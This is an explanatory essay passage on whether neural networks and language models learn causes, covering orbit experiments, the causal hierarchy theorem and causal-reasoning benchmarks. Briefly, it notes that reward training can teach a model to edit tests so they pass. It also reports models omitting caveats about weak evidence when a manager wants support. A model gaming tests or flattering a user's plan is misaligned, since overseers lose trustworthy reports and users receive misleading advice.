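In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found part of the reason in how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate word. Before training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, its map of space was so poor that a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. In a simpler experiment, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of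 intervals doubled.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up as the network continued from its own predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. GraphCast's training on its own predictions serves the same purpose.

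They then tested whether a simple weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could reproduce familiar quantities. When the network had a memory of 100 positions, the sums matched the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match) and the force less well (about 0.9). This network was apparently fitting an ellipse and continuing along it, as Kepler might have done.

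When Liu and colleagues cut the memory to two positions, the match to the force rose to 0.999 and the match to the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Two positions are enough because force changes a planet's velocity. Over short, equal intervals,

next position ≈ current position + last step + change caused by the sun's pull.

If a planet moved from 10.0 to 10.5 and gravity shortens its next step by 0.1, it will arrive at 10.9. A network with access to only two positions can't fit an ellipse directly, but it can predict well if it computes the gravitational pull.

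### Did the researchers supply the theory?

Liu and colleagues' changes supplied part of the theory, though not all of it. Treating nearby positions as similar is a very general assumption that suits weather maps as well as orbits, and adding noise is not specific to gravity. Nobody built into the network the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

The short memory is more specific. Liu and colleagues say they tried two positions because, under Newton's laws, the next position depends on the current one and the one before. A researcher who had never heard of Newton might have tried many memory lengths but would have had no reason to choose two, because the networks with longer memories predicted better. Choosing the most accurate network would have led to ellipses.

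They also made the problem easier by giving the sun the same strength in every simulation, so a planet's position determines the pull on it. Vafa and colleagues used suns of different masses. Two positions give a planet's speed but not the strength of its sun's pull, so a network with that memory would need at least one more position to calculate the pull.

It is also unclear whether the short-memory network would pass the original test. Liu and colleagues could read the force from its internal numbers, but only because they knew what to look for. Vafa and colleagues asked the harder question of whether a network would use such a quantity when learning a new task from a few examples.

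Human physicists have always started with assumptions too. Newton inherited the idea that a body keeps moving in a straight line unless something acts on it, which implies that a curved orbit needs a force. GraphCast's designers gave their network two past states of the atmosphere, as Liu and colleagues did with the planets. Anderson was wrong to think that data could replace such choices, but a model can predict a lot with only a few general ones.

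### Familiar cases, changed conditions and new questions

All three systems predicted familiar cases very well, and for those cases a theory might have added little. If an astronomer wants only to know where an undisturbed planet will be next month, an ellipse is enough. But if a space probe fires its engine halfway round its orbit, the old ellipse is wrong, and a program that fits one curve to all the past positions will keep making errors until it stops using those from before the engine fired. A program that calculates forces needs only the probe's new position and velocity. Liu and colleagues expect a similar advantage for networks that learn forces, but their main experiments did not test it.

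When conditions change, a system that learns only correlations can recover if someone keeps giving it correct answers. This worked for flu because doctors sent in new reports every week. It can't work for a storm stronger than any on record, because the forecast has to be right before anyone has observed such a storm. Forecasters can use a physics-based model to simulate storms like this and train a network on them, but then the training data depend on a theory.

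A system's good predictions don't show whether it can answer a new kind of question. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly but got the forces wrong. Weather networks have a mixed record. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added a steady source of heat over the tropics to Huawei's network Pangu-Weather. It produced patterns of wind and pressure like those that physics predicts, although its training had included no such artificial case. But in 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that very small disturbances, which should grow quickly, grew far too slowly in the same network.

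Meteorologists could tell the good answer from the bad one by comparing both with a theory of the atmosphere. A hospital that wants to know what would happen if it sent some pneumonia patients home has no comparable theory, so it needs an experiment or other evidence about causes.

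## Can a system trained to predict text learn what causes what?

Whether a hospital can safely send some pneumonia patients home is a question about the effect of an action. Pearl argued in 2018 that systems that learn only associations cannot answer such questions, and he listed seven tasks that he thought were beyond them. Other researchers have since turned the argument behind this claim into a theorem.

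### Two explanations of the same data

Countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person. A 2012 study found a correlation of 0.79. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to show how different causes can produce similar data. The figures below adapt that example to 800 imaginary countries.

| | Many prizes | Few prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a lot of chocolate | 100 | 100 |
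| Eat little chocolate | 100 | 500 |

At least two causal models produce exactly these figures:

- Chocolate causes prizes. A quarter of the countries eat a lot of chocolate, which gives them a 1 in 2 chance of winning many prizes. The other countries have a 1 in 6 chance.
- Wealth causes both. Half of the countries are rich. Each rich country has a 1 in 2 chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 1 in 2 chance of winning many prizes. Poor countries do neither.

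Suppose every country starts eating a lot of chocolate. If chocolate causes prizes, 400 countries will win many prizes. If wealth causes both, the number will stay at 200. Someone who had recorded only chocolate and prizes could not tell which would happen, even with data on eight million countries.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the *causal hierarchy theorem* in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It shows that for almost any causal model, there is another that matches it on everything anyone could observe but gives a different result for some intervention. Similarly, even the results of every possible experiment usually don't settle what would have happened if things had been different.

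"Almost any" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) sets out, so a model picked at random would have no chance of being one. For the step from observations to interventions, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) finds no exceptions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that, in one family of worst cases, the extra information needed to predict interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, even with unlimited observations.

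A larger network or a better training method can't get around the theorem, because the problem is in the data. But the theorem applies only to a learner that has observations and nothing else. An economist who also knew which countries were rich, and could assume there were no other confounders, could adjust for wealth as in the barometer example.

### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues noticed that observational data can contain answers to causal questions when the data is text. A researcher could try to establish that air gets colder as altitude increases by taking measurements in many places, but anyone can also read it in Wikipedia. How often a sentence appears in an encyclopaedia is observational data, yet the sentence may answer a question about intervention, such as what would happen to a thermometer if someone carried it up a mountain.

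In "Causal Parrots" (2023), Zečević et al. call a causal model "meta" if observing it is enough to answer questions about interventions in another model. Text about the world can work this way. They conjecture that a language model gives a correct causal answer only when the relevant fact was in its training data and repeating it kept the training error low. On this view, language models are "causal parrots" that recite what people have found out, and would recite people's mistakes in the same way.

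Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved their conjecture. To do so, they would need to find where each fact came from in the training data and show that repeating it was the best response, which they consider infeasible or at least extremely difficult. One of their own results also counts against a strict version of the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six of their questions about chains of causes between things with made-up names such as "Quab" and "Blaong". It could not have found those answers in an encyclopaedia. It may have copied a pattern of reasoning, but it would still have had to apply that pattern to new cases, which is more than reciting a fact.

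They also suggest that understanding something requires learning it from measurements rather than from reading about the results. By that standard, most doctors do not understand that smoking causes lung cancer, because they learned it from textbooks. A better test is what someone can do with the fact, such as whether a doctor can work out what it implies for a patient whose circumstances the textbook doesn't mention.

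### Galileo, flying machines and the need to experiment

Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that a system trained on past text can't get beyond it. They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything people had written by then. Most of those texts put the earth at the centre of the universe, so Felin and Holweg think the model would have described Galileo as deluded. They think it would have been more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, a respected astronomer. In their view, a language model has no standard of truth except how often a claim appears in its training text.

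A model trained only on the books available in 1633 would probably have learned that the earth stood still, as most educated people who relied on those books did. Galileo had used a telescope to see moons circling Jupiter in 1610, and then phases of Venus that Ptolemy's earth-centred system could not produce. Like most of his critics, the model would have had no telescope. Predicting text also doesn't mean agreeing with the majority, because a model has to learn the arguments of Galileo's supporters to predict what they wrote.

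Felin and Holweg's other main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a machine carrying a person could never fly. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. They had divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what to test. Felin and Holweg use the term "data-belief asymmetry" for a belief that goes beyond the evidence. They think new knowledge depends on such beliefs, because people who hold them try experiments that look unpromising given the existing data.

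Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be true. Other inventors also had theories, and their machines crashed. The Wrights succeeded partly because they tested their ideas in a wind tunnel, so the example supports experiment at least as much as theory. Felin and Holweg also claim that a language model cannot solve new problems. That is no longer true, since models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. But checking a proof doesn't require physical experiments, which the Wrights needed to find out whether their machine would fly.

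Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, also think that language models have no way to check the explanations they produce. They give the example of a man found unconscious next to a spilt cup of coffee. A model asked what might have happened can suggest that he slipped or that he fainted, and then rank slipping as more likely, without checking which it was. They contrast a person, who sees smoke and infers a real fire, with a model whose training has made "fire" a likely word after "smoke". They concede that people have put so much causal knowledge into text that such associations often give the right answer.

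Some models write out intermediate steps before answering. Floridi and colleagues think this makes no fundamental difference, because the steps are also predicted tokens. But we can't infer what a network calculates from the fact that it predicts tokens. One network in the orbit experiments was trained only to predict the next position, and it apparently did so by calculating the sun's pull. Floridi and colleagues' point about checking doesn't depend on what a network calculates, because even a detective who reasoned perfectly would have to examine the man or the floor to tell whether the man had slipped.

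### Text already contains experiments

On social media, Pearl at first dismissed large models as "castles in the air", a remark that Zečević and colleagues quote. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether language models had changed his view that machine learning was confined to seeing. He replied that the limits he had described apply to data collected directly from the environment. Language models learn from text by people who already had causal models of the world, so they can pass on those people's conclusions without access to the data behind them.

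Text contains the results of experiments as well as conclusions. If someone had given chocolate to countries chosen at random and reported that prizes did not increase, that one report would favour the wealth explanation, which observing any number of countries could not do. This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, which is about learners that have only observed chocolate and prizes. A model trained on the report also has the result of an experiment.

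Stories and records also describe what people knew, what they decided and what happened next. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a program could learn about causes from such descriptions. The descriptions are most useful when they include what the person knew. If surgeons write down that they chose keyhole surgery because the stones were small, a reader can allow for the size of the stones.

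Words can help a model identify causes even without a report of an experiment. The correlation between two unlabelled columns of numbers doesn't show which is the cause. If the columns are labelled "altitude" and "temperature", a language model can draw on what people have written about mountains. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kiciman, Ness and colleagues found that models produced correct causal arguments with high probability across many tasks.

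Text contains mistaken causal claims, such as the claim that eating chocolate makes nations clever, and training rewards a model for predicting these as well as the corrections. To tell them apart, the model has to rely on signs of quality in the text, such as a description of how researchers ran a trial.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it still makes good decisions when conditions change. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To judge who is most at risk, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

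They proved that if an agent makes the best possible decision under a large enough set of changes, an observer can reconstruct a causal model from its decisions alone. The method is to look for the points at which the agent changes its choice. The barometer shows how this works:

1. An agent that can't see the weather bets on "storm" or "no storm" and wins a point if it is right.
2. We tell it that we will push the needle down. Storms come on 16% of days when somebody does this, so a good agent bets on "no storm".
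3. We then change the plan. With probability *q* we will use an imaginary machine to create a storm, and otherwise we will push the needle down. The chance of a storm is now *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.16.
4. This chance passes 50% when *q* passes 0.34 ÷ 0.84, or about 40%. A good agent switches its bet at that point.

If we see the agent switch at 40%, we can work backwards to the 16%. An agent that mistook the needle for a cause would expect storms on 50% of the days when we pushed it down, so it would switch as soon as *q* rose above zero. Other combinations of changes would reveal the rest of the causal model.

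The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable that affects its success, and with random mixtures of those changes. The best decision has to depend on the conditions. The agent's decision must not affect the outcome it is trying to predict, which is true of forecasting a storm but not of treating a patient. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that removes this restriction. The theorem also has rare exceptions. For example, if a variable affects only the spread of the outcomes and not their average, the agent's decisions may not reveal it.

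No agent is perfect, so Richens and Everitt also considered agents whose decisions are slightly worse than the best possible. An observer can then reconstruct an approximate model. Its errors are roughly proportional to the agent's shortfall, and it may leave out weak causal links.

The result applies only to agents this robust, and nobody has shown that any language model is one. "Learned" also has a limited meaning here. An enormous table listing the right decision for every situation would count as having learned the causal model, because an observer could reconstruct the model from it, even though nothing in the table represented a cause.

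The two theorems are consistent. An agent that had learned only from observing chocolate and prizes could not reliably make the right decisions after an intervention, because we could infer the true explanation from those decisions but not from the agent's data. Richens and Everitt likewise conclude that rewarding an agent for success in many environments favours a causal model, but that the agent still can't learn one that its training data leave undetermined.

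### Does training compare sentences as an experimenter compares cases?

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models do learn causal structure from text, and that they do it by variational induction, as in Mill's methods. In his account, the next token is the phenomenon to explain, and the earlier tokens, with their positions, are its circumstances. He gives four sentences about translation as an example, starting with one that says the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". They differ as follows:

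| "Word" or "token" | English | Other language | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | dog | German | Hund |
| Token | dog | German | Hund |
| Word | dog | French | chien |
| Word | cat | German | Katze |

Writing "token" instead of "word" doesn't change the last word, but changing the animal or the language does. A network that hasn't learned this will predict at least one of the sentences badly, so training will push it to learn it. Networks can easily represent the combination of animal and language. If *x*₁ is 1 when "dog" appears and *x*₂ is 1 when "German" appears, then max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) is 1 when both appear and 0 otherwise.

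Pietsch points out that developers look for varied text and usually delete repeated sentences. Researchers at Google reported in 2022 that removing duplicates made training faster and the resulting models better. If language models learned mainly from repetition, developers would be throwing away useful evidence. He is right that much of what the models learn depends on variety. Someone who saw only the sentences about "word", "dog" and German and about "token", "cat" and French could not tell which of the three differences changed the last word.

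But the network is still trained to match a frequency. Pietsch shows that the training penalty is lowest when the probability the network assigns to a token equals the proportion of times that token comes next in the training text.

Pietsch thinks training nevertheless favours causes over things that merely accompany them. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, and whether people wear raincoats matches whether the street is wet 95% of the time. A network that relies on raincoats to predict a wet street will make more mistakes than one that relies on rain, so training should teach it to ignore the raincoats. But if the text mentions only the raincoats, the network will make the fewest mistakes by relying on them.

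### The homogeneity condition

Mill's method of difference works only if nothing else relevant changes between the cases being compared, which Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition. For a language model, the preceding tokens must include or reflect everything that affects the next one. Pietsch finds this plausible because the training passages are long, and he argues that the success of language models justifies the assumption in hindsight. He also accepts that the tokens may leave out relevant circumstances, such as the speaker's psychology or situation.

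Accurate prediction cannot justify the assumption when the question is about causes. A model could be trained on thousands of reports that state which operation a patient had for kidney stones and whether it succeeded, but never the size of the stones. If the patients were like those in the 1986 study, the model would rate keyhole surgery above open surgery, and its predictions would hold up on new reports of the same kind. Reports from more hospitals and in more varied language would not reveal the confounding as long as surgeons kept choosing keyhole surgery for small stones and the reports kept omitting stone size.

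The wording of a text can also affect which words follow even when the thing it describes doesn't cause what those words describe. In a weather report, changing "the barometer needle fell" to "the barometer needle rose" makes the word "storm" less likely to follow, although moving the needle has no effect on storms. In a novel, the causal order may even be reversed, since an author may mention a falling barometer in chapter nine because she has already decided to sink a ship in chapter ten.

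Pietsch's method treats causal connections the same way as connections of grammar and definition. "Bachelor" makes "unmarried" more likely because of what the word means, not because bachelorhood prevents marriage. Pietsch considers this equal treatment an advantage in modelling language, and it does help with predicting text. But someone who wants to change an outcome needs to know which connections are causal.

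Text can supply some of what is missing. If a passage describes someone pushing a barometer's needle down with a finger, the next sentence is unlikely to report a storm. A network that predicts both this passage and ordinary weather reports has to treat a needle moved by hand differently from one moved by air pressure. From enough such passages about enough subjects, a network might learn a general distinction between observing and intervening, and apply it to things nobody has written about. Pietsch's argument doesn't guarantee this, and the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule it out.

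Pietsch compares training to the experimental method, but an experimenter decides what to vary, whereas a model in its first stage of training gets only the variation that writers happened to produce. The model is like someone who tries to find the cause of food poisoning by comparing what the diners ate after they have fallen ill.

### Learning by acting

Training by reward lets a model produce some of the variation itself. When the task is to repair a faulty program, developers often have the model attempt the repair several times, run tests on each attempt, and reward the better ones. The program and the tests stay the same, but the attempts differ because the model's tokens are chosen partly at random, so the attempts amount to a small randomised trial of different repairs.

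An agent able to give chocolate to randomly chosen countries could learn the same way. Suppose 10 of 20 countries that received it went on to win many prizes. That result would be about 18 times as likely if chocolate causes prizes as if wealth causes both. Observing the original 800 countries gave no evidence for either explanation over the other.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) makes explicit that what an agent can learn from acting depends on what it can change. For example, someone who can move a barometer's needle but can't change the air pressure can learn that the needle doesn't cause storms, but not what would happen if the pressure changed.

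Models can also use the results of their actions after training. For example, a model can run a program, receive an error message and use it in its next attempt. This provides the checking step that Floridi and colleagues found missing. They would reply that needing a tool shows the model can't check its answers alone. That is fair, but people who use such a system rely on the model and the tool together. A system with tools can also produce new data, which Felin and Holweg consider a strength of human reasoning.

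In 2025 Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a related result about agents. If an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can reconstruct from its choices a model of what its actions do. The result applies when the agent can fully observe its environment, which it cannot do in a hospital.

Learning from reward can also go wrong. If a model can pass the tests by editing them, then editing the tests does cause a high score, and the model may learn to do that instead of repairing the program. A model also can't learn from practice on software what happens to pneumonia patients who go home early. For that, it depends on what doctors have tried and written down.

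## How well do language models tell correlation from causation in tests?

Language models train on text that describes experiments and mechanisms, so they could have learned a lot about causes. Researchers have been testing how much they learned since 2023. The early tests use yes-or-no questions that include all the necessary facts. More recent tests require the model to analyse data or choose experiments.

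### The first exams

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions. In each, the model is given all the correlations among two to six variables and must judge whether a causal claim follows. In the simplest questions, the model is told only that A correlates with B, which does not show that A causes B. For example, ice cream sales and attendance at swimming pools may both go up in hot weather.

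Some causal claims do follow from correlations. Suppose a test question involves only three variables, and A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. A and B would normally correlate if C caused both, or if one of them caused C and C caused the other. The only arrangement left is that A and B both cause C. This conclusion depends on there being no other variables, because in real life an unrecorded cause could link A with C.

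GPT-4 did badly in 2023. It accepted 48% of the claims that followed, but only 21% of all the claims it accepted did follow. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for random guessing. Accuracy would have been misleading, because a program that always answered "no" would have been right 85% of the time.

Models did much better after training on Corr2Cause questions. The best one scored 95, but its score fell to 55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims, and to 68 when they replaced the letters A, B and C with Z, Y and X. In the original questions, phrases such as "a cause for" were correlated with the answer "no". The model had apparently learned to use such correlations as *shortcuts*, surface patterns that yield right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure.

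In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) got better results from five models without training them. They split each question into the steps of a standard procedure for finding causes, which removes links between independent variables and then works out the direction of the remaining links. The improvement held when they reworded the questions. The models could therefore do more of the reasoning than the first scores suggested, at least when someone else chose the steps.

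CLadder (Jin et al., 2023) covers all three of Pearl's kinds of question. It generates questions from templates and supplies the causal structure and usually some probabilities. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh et al., 2025) quotes an example in which blowing out a candle that has wax makes the room dark, and this candle has wax. Would the room be dark if nobody had blown out the candle? In another version, having a brother makes the room dark, so common sense doesn't help.

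### Passing CLadder without causal reasoning

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested old and new models on them. Guessing would get about half of them right. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, GPT-4 scored 71.0%, and GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% when it could reason before answering.

They then gave the questions to a random forest, an older method that combines the answers of many simple decision trees. It used only surface features of each question, such as its length, some of the numbers in it, and whether it contained phrases like "less likely". After training on other CLadder questions, it scored 86.8%.

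Some of the shortcuts are easy to find. A question might say that 40% of patients recover without a drug and 55% with it, and ask whether taking the drug will increase the chance of recovery. In questions of this type, comparing the first two numbers almost always gives the right answer, even when the question contains seven numbers. An analyst can't rely on that comparison in practice. In the kidney stone study, keyhole surgery had the higher overall success rate, but not after adjusting for the size of the stones.

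Clarke and colleagues conclude that the newest models most likely learned such patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. People have copied the questions to many public websites since 2023, so nobody can rule this out. But the scores for different types of question fit the explanation only in part:

| | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
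| Average effect of a treatment | 97% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 73% | 70% | 95% |
| Counterfactuals | 49% | 72% | 93% | 94% |
| All ten types | 87% | 84% | 94% | 95% |

Collider bias arises when someone divides cases by a shared effect of two causes, as in the earlier example of patients who had often been in hospital. CLadder's questions about it have the simplest shortcut, because the answer is always "no" if the question is whether one thing affects the other and "yes" if the question is whether it does not. The random forest got every one right. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned CLadder's shortcuts, it should have done well here, but it got only 70% even with reasoning.

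On the counterfactual questions, like the one about the candle, the random forest by contrast did no better than chance. The features it used therefore can't explain why both GPT models got more than 90%, though other patterns in the wording might. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on the whole test from 76% to 92%. Its training data were the same with and without reasoning, so some of its success came from working through the question.

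### Taking information out of the questions

Clarke and colleagues also removed the background statement and the description of what causes what. In principle nobody can calculate a causal effect without that information, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

A model may have ignored the causal structure, or it may have used the structure when given it and guessed it otherwise. The variable names and the choice of probabilities give strong hints. For instance, if a question supplies separate recovery rates for men and women, the correct answer probably requires adjusting for sex. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a model can do well on CLadder without being told the causal structure.

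When Clarke and colleagues removed the probabilities from the questions, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Ordinary knowledge could explain part of that margin, because many CLadder stories have the outcome a reader would expect. Since these questions give no probabilities, a right answer is not evidence that the model calculated anything.

They also found that some answers depended on irrelevant words. GPT-5.2 got one question right in all 100 attempts, but when they changed "hard-working" to "working", it got almost every attempt wrong. It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 wasn't reasoning carefully about those questions. But it was apparently answering without reasoning first, and when it did reason first, it got 99% of questions of this type right.

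### Why did new models fail CounterBench?

If models had learned to reason about causes in general, they should also do well on a similar exam. Clarke and colleagues tried CounterBench, whose 1,200 questions use invented words. One of them goes roughly like this:

1. Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk.
2. The absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim.
3. Either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, Zimb causes Yurd, and Yurd causes Wrox.
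4. Would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee?

Wrox would occur without Nuv, because there would then be no Druk, and the absence of Druk causes Plog, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. One model that Chen and colleagues tested produced the right diagram, but its answer ignored the word "absence" and stated that without Druk there would be no Plog. Two doctoral students who knew causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions.

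Every GPT model that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while guessing would score 50%. They treat this as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to other tests. But their prompt asked for a one-word answer, which makes a large difference for some models. In the original study, GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% with a prompt that took it through the steps of a causal analysis, and 89.4% with a more detailed procedure that included worked examples and a final check.

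The one-word format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 50% and 52% even when they could reason before answering. It is hard to believe that neither can follow a chain of causes that GPT-4o, a much older model, could follow with help. They more likely gave the same answer to nearly every question. Exactly half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that does this scores 50%, as GPT-4o mini did on four of the five question types in the original study. Counting each model's yes and no answers would help to test this. The new models may have read the questions differently than intended. For example, "Nuv causes Druk" does not strictly mean that Druk never occurs without Nuv.

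The random forest scored 79% on CounterBench, far above the GPT models. It can't trace a chain of causes, so the wording of CounterBench questions must also reveal many of the answers. But this result is odd too, because the forest scored only 49% on CLadder's own counterfactual questions. Four smaller models also improved on CounterBench after training on 4,000 CLadder questions, from about 50% to between 59% and 72%, so some of what they learned carried over, whether it was reasoning or patterns that the two tests share.

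Clarke and colleagues have shown that a high score on CLadder is weak evidence of causal reasoning, though this doesn't mean that the newest models can't reason about causes. They recommend that anyone who publishes such a test either keep the question generator secret or report how well a simple program does after training on the same questions.

### Analysing data and knowing when to decline

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) uses tasks that are closer to an analyst's work. A program generates a causal system and data from it, and a language model writes a story describing the system. The agent, a language model that can run code, receives the story and the data but not the equations behind them. Some variables appear only through several noisy measurements. Some questions can't be answered from the story and data, and the right response to those is to decline.

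In one story, farmers receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Both the decision to irrigate and the erosion also depend on how easily water soaks into the ground, which nobody has measured. The question is which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. The agent can also reply that the data do not determine this effect, which is correct here.

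A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Suppose 30% of farmers irrigate without the subsidy and 70% with it, and farms offered the subsidy lose two more tonnes of soil per hectare on average. If the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, and never discourages anyone from irrigating, the extra erosion comes from the 40% of farmers who irrigate only when subsidised. Irrigation must therefore cost their land an average of 2 ÷ 0.4, or five, extra tonnes per hectare. The other 60% either always irrigate or never do, and their soil may be different. The average effect of irrigation across all farms would be two tonnes if it has no effect on their land, and eight if it adds ten tonnes of erosion there.

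An agent can't simply decline whenever a confounder is unmeasured, because sometimes there is another way to the answer. One method, which depends on what statisticians call the front-door criterion, would have worked on a version of Fisher's genetic explanation of lung cancer. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and an unmeasured gene affects both smoking and cancer but not the tar. Half of an imaginary population smokes:

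| | Have tar in their lungs | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 90% | 15% | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 7% | 2% |

Smokers get cancer at a rate of 14.5% and non-smokers at 2.5%, a difference of 12 percentage points. To remove the part that comes from the gene, we compare people with the same smoking habits, among whom tar adds five points to the risk. Smoking makes tar 80 points more common, so it adds 0.8 × 5, or four points. The other eight come from the gene, although nobody measured it. This method works only if the gene has no effect on how much tar stays in the lungs, which we can't confirm from the data.

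Leban and colleagues gave 12 agents a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a hard one of 200, three times each. Only 34 tasks on the realistic exam called for a yes-or-no answer or a decision to decline. GPT-6 Astra passed these 96.1% of the time, and passed 32 of them in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%, and Claude Fable 5.1 69%, though Fable's score counts its provider's safety refusals as failures. On the hard exam, which left out stories that had triggered a refusal in an earlier check, Astra passed 90% and Fable 5.1 passed 85%.

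All the agents were very good at reading the causal structure from the story. Their most common reasoning mistake was claiming they could work out an effect when they could not, usually because something like the farmers' subsidy made it impossible. Even models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

The agents were also overconfident about numbers. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow. Astra ranked fourth overall on the hard exam because of this weakness, behind GLM 5.3, Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

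CausalDS gives better evidence than CLadder because an agent can't get an accurate numerical estimate from the wording of a question. But its generator is public, so future models could learn its patterns too. The story also states what causes what. An agent that does well can apply causal assumptions to data but may not be able to find out which assumptions are true.

### Finding the cause of a fault

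*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests that by giving agents a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. Each system has about 25 controls, and the agent can run up to 15 experiments before it recommends a fix. The researchers assign the controls' effects at random, so knowing about real greenhouses helps little. A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement, but to pass, the agent must also explain the cause correctly.

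GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4%, although it did very well on a companion test where the question specified the effect or decision to investigate. The single-run scores are unreliable, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same 54 systems.

The share of systems that each model fixed, with or without the right explanation, depended heavily on what was wrong:

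| What was wrong | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting could reach the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| The treatment worked only at a moderate dose | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| The correlation pointed in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes each did part of the damage | 6% | 0% | 2% |

The two GPT models usually found the right controls and moved them in the helpful direction, but in about half of the systems they never tried a combination or dose that worked. Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped earlier, and individually tested a control that acted on the cause in only 59% of the systems. When any agent tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation, so the agents, like the students with the wheel, could improve a system without fully understanding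 it.

A simple program did almost as well as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. It measured the system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, then tested them in experiments. It fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for a program that tried controls at random. The correlations were often misleading, but they were a useful guide to what to test first, and the program caught many of the mistakes by running experiments.

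The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agents. The program kept all its data, while an agent saw only its latest result and its own notes unless it wrote code to look up earlier results. When the researchers let GPT-6 Astra see the whole history, it passed in 56% of the systems, up from 41% in its first run. The systems are also artificial. In a real greenhouse, an agent could use knowledge of plants to rule out many of the controls before the first experiment.

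### Knowing the problem but not mentioning it

All these exams make it obvious that the question is about causes, but people who ask for advice often don't. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* tested whether four models would still point out weak evidence. In one of its six scenarios, companies that adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs on average, but they may also have differed from other companies in size or industry.

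With one prompt, the models had to examine the figures academically, "from the perspective of causal relationships", and between 92% and 100% of each model's answers identified a specific problem, such as a confounder. In the other prompt, a manager wanted advice for a management meeting based on the same figures, and only 7% to 18% of the answers identified a specific problem.

Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the manager asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five, the manager had a course of action in mind and wanted help to plan or present it. Only one of the 200 answers to those five scenarios mentioned a specific problem with the evidence. But when the researcher replied, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships," each model changed between 71% and 100% of its incautious answers to cautious ones.

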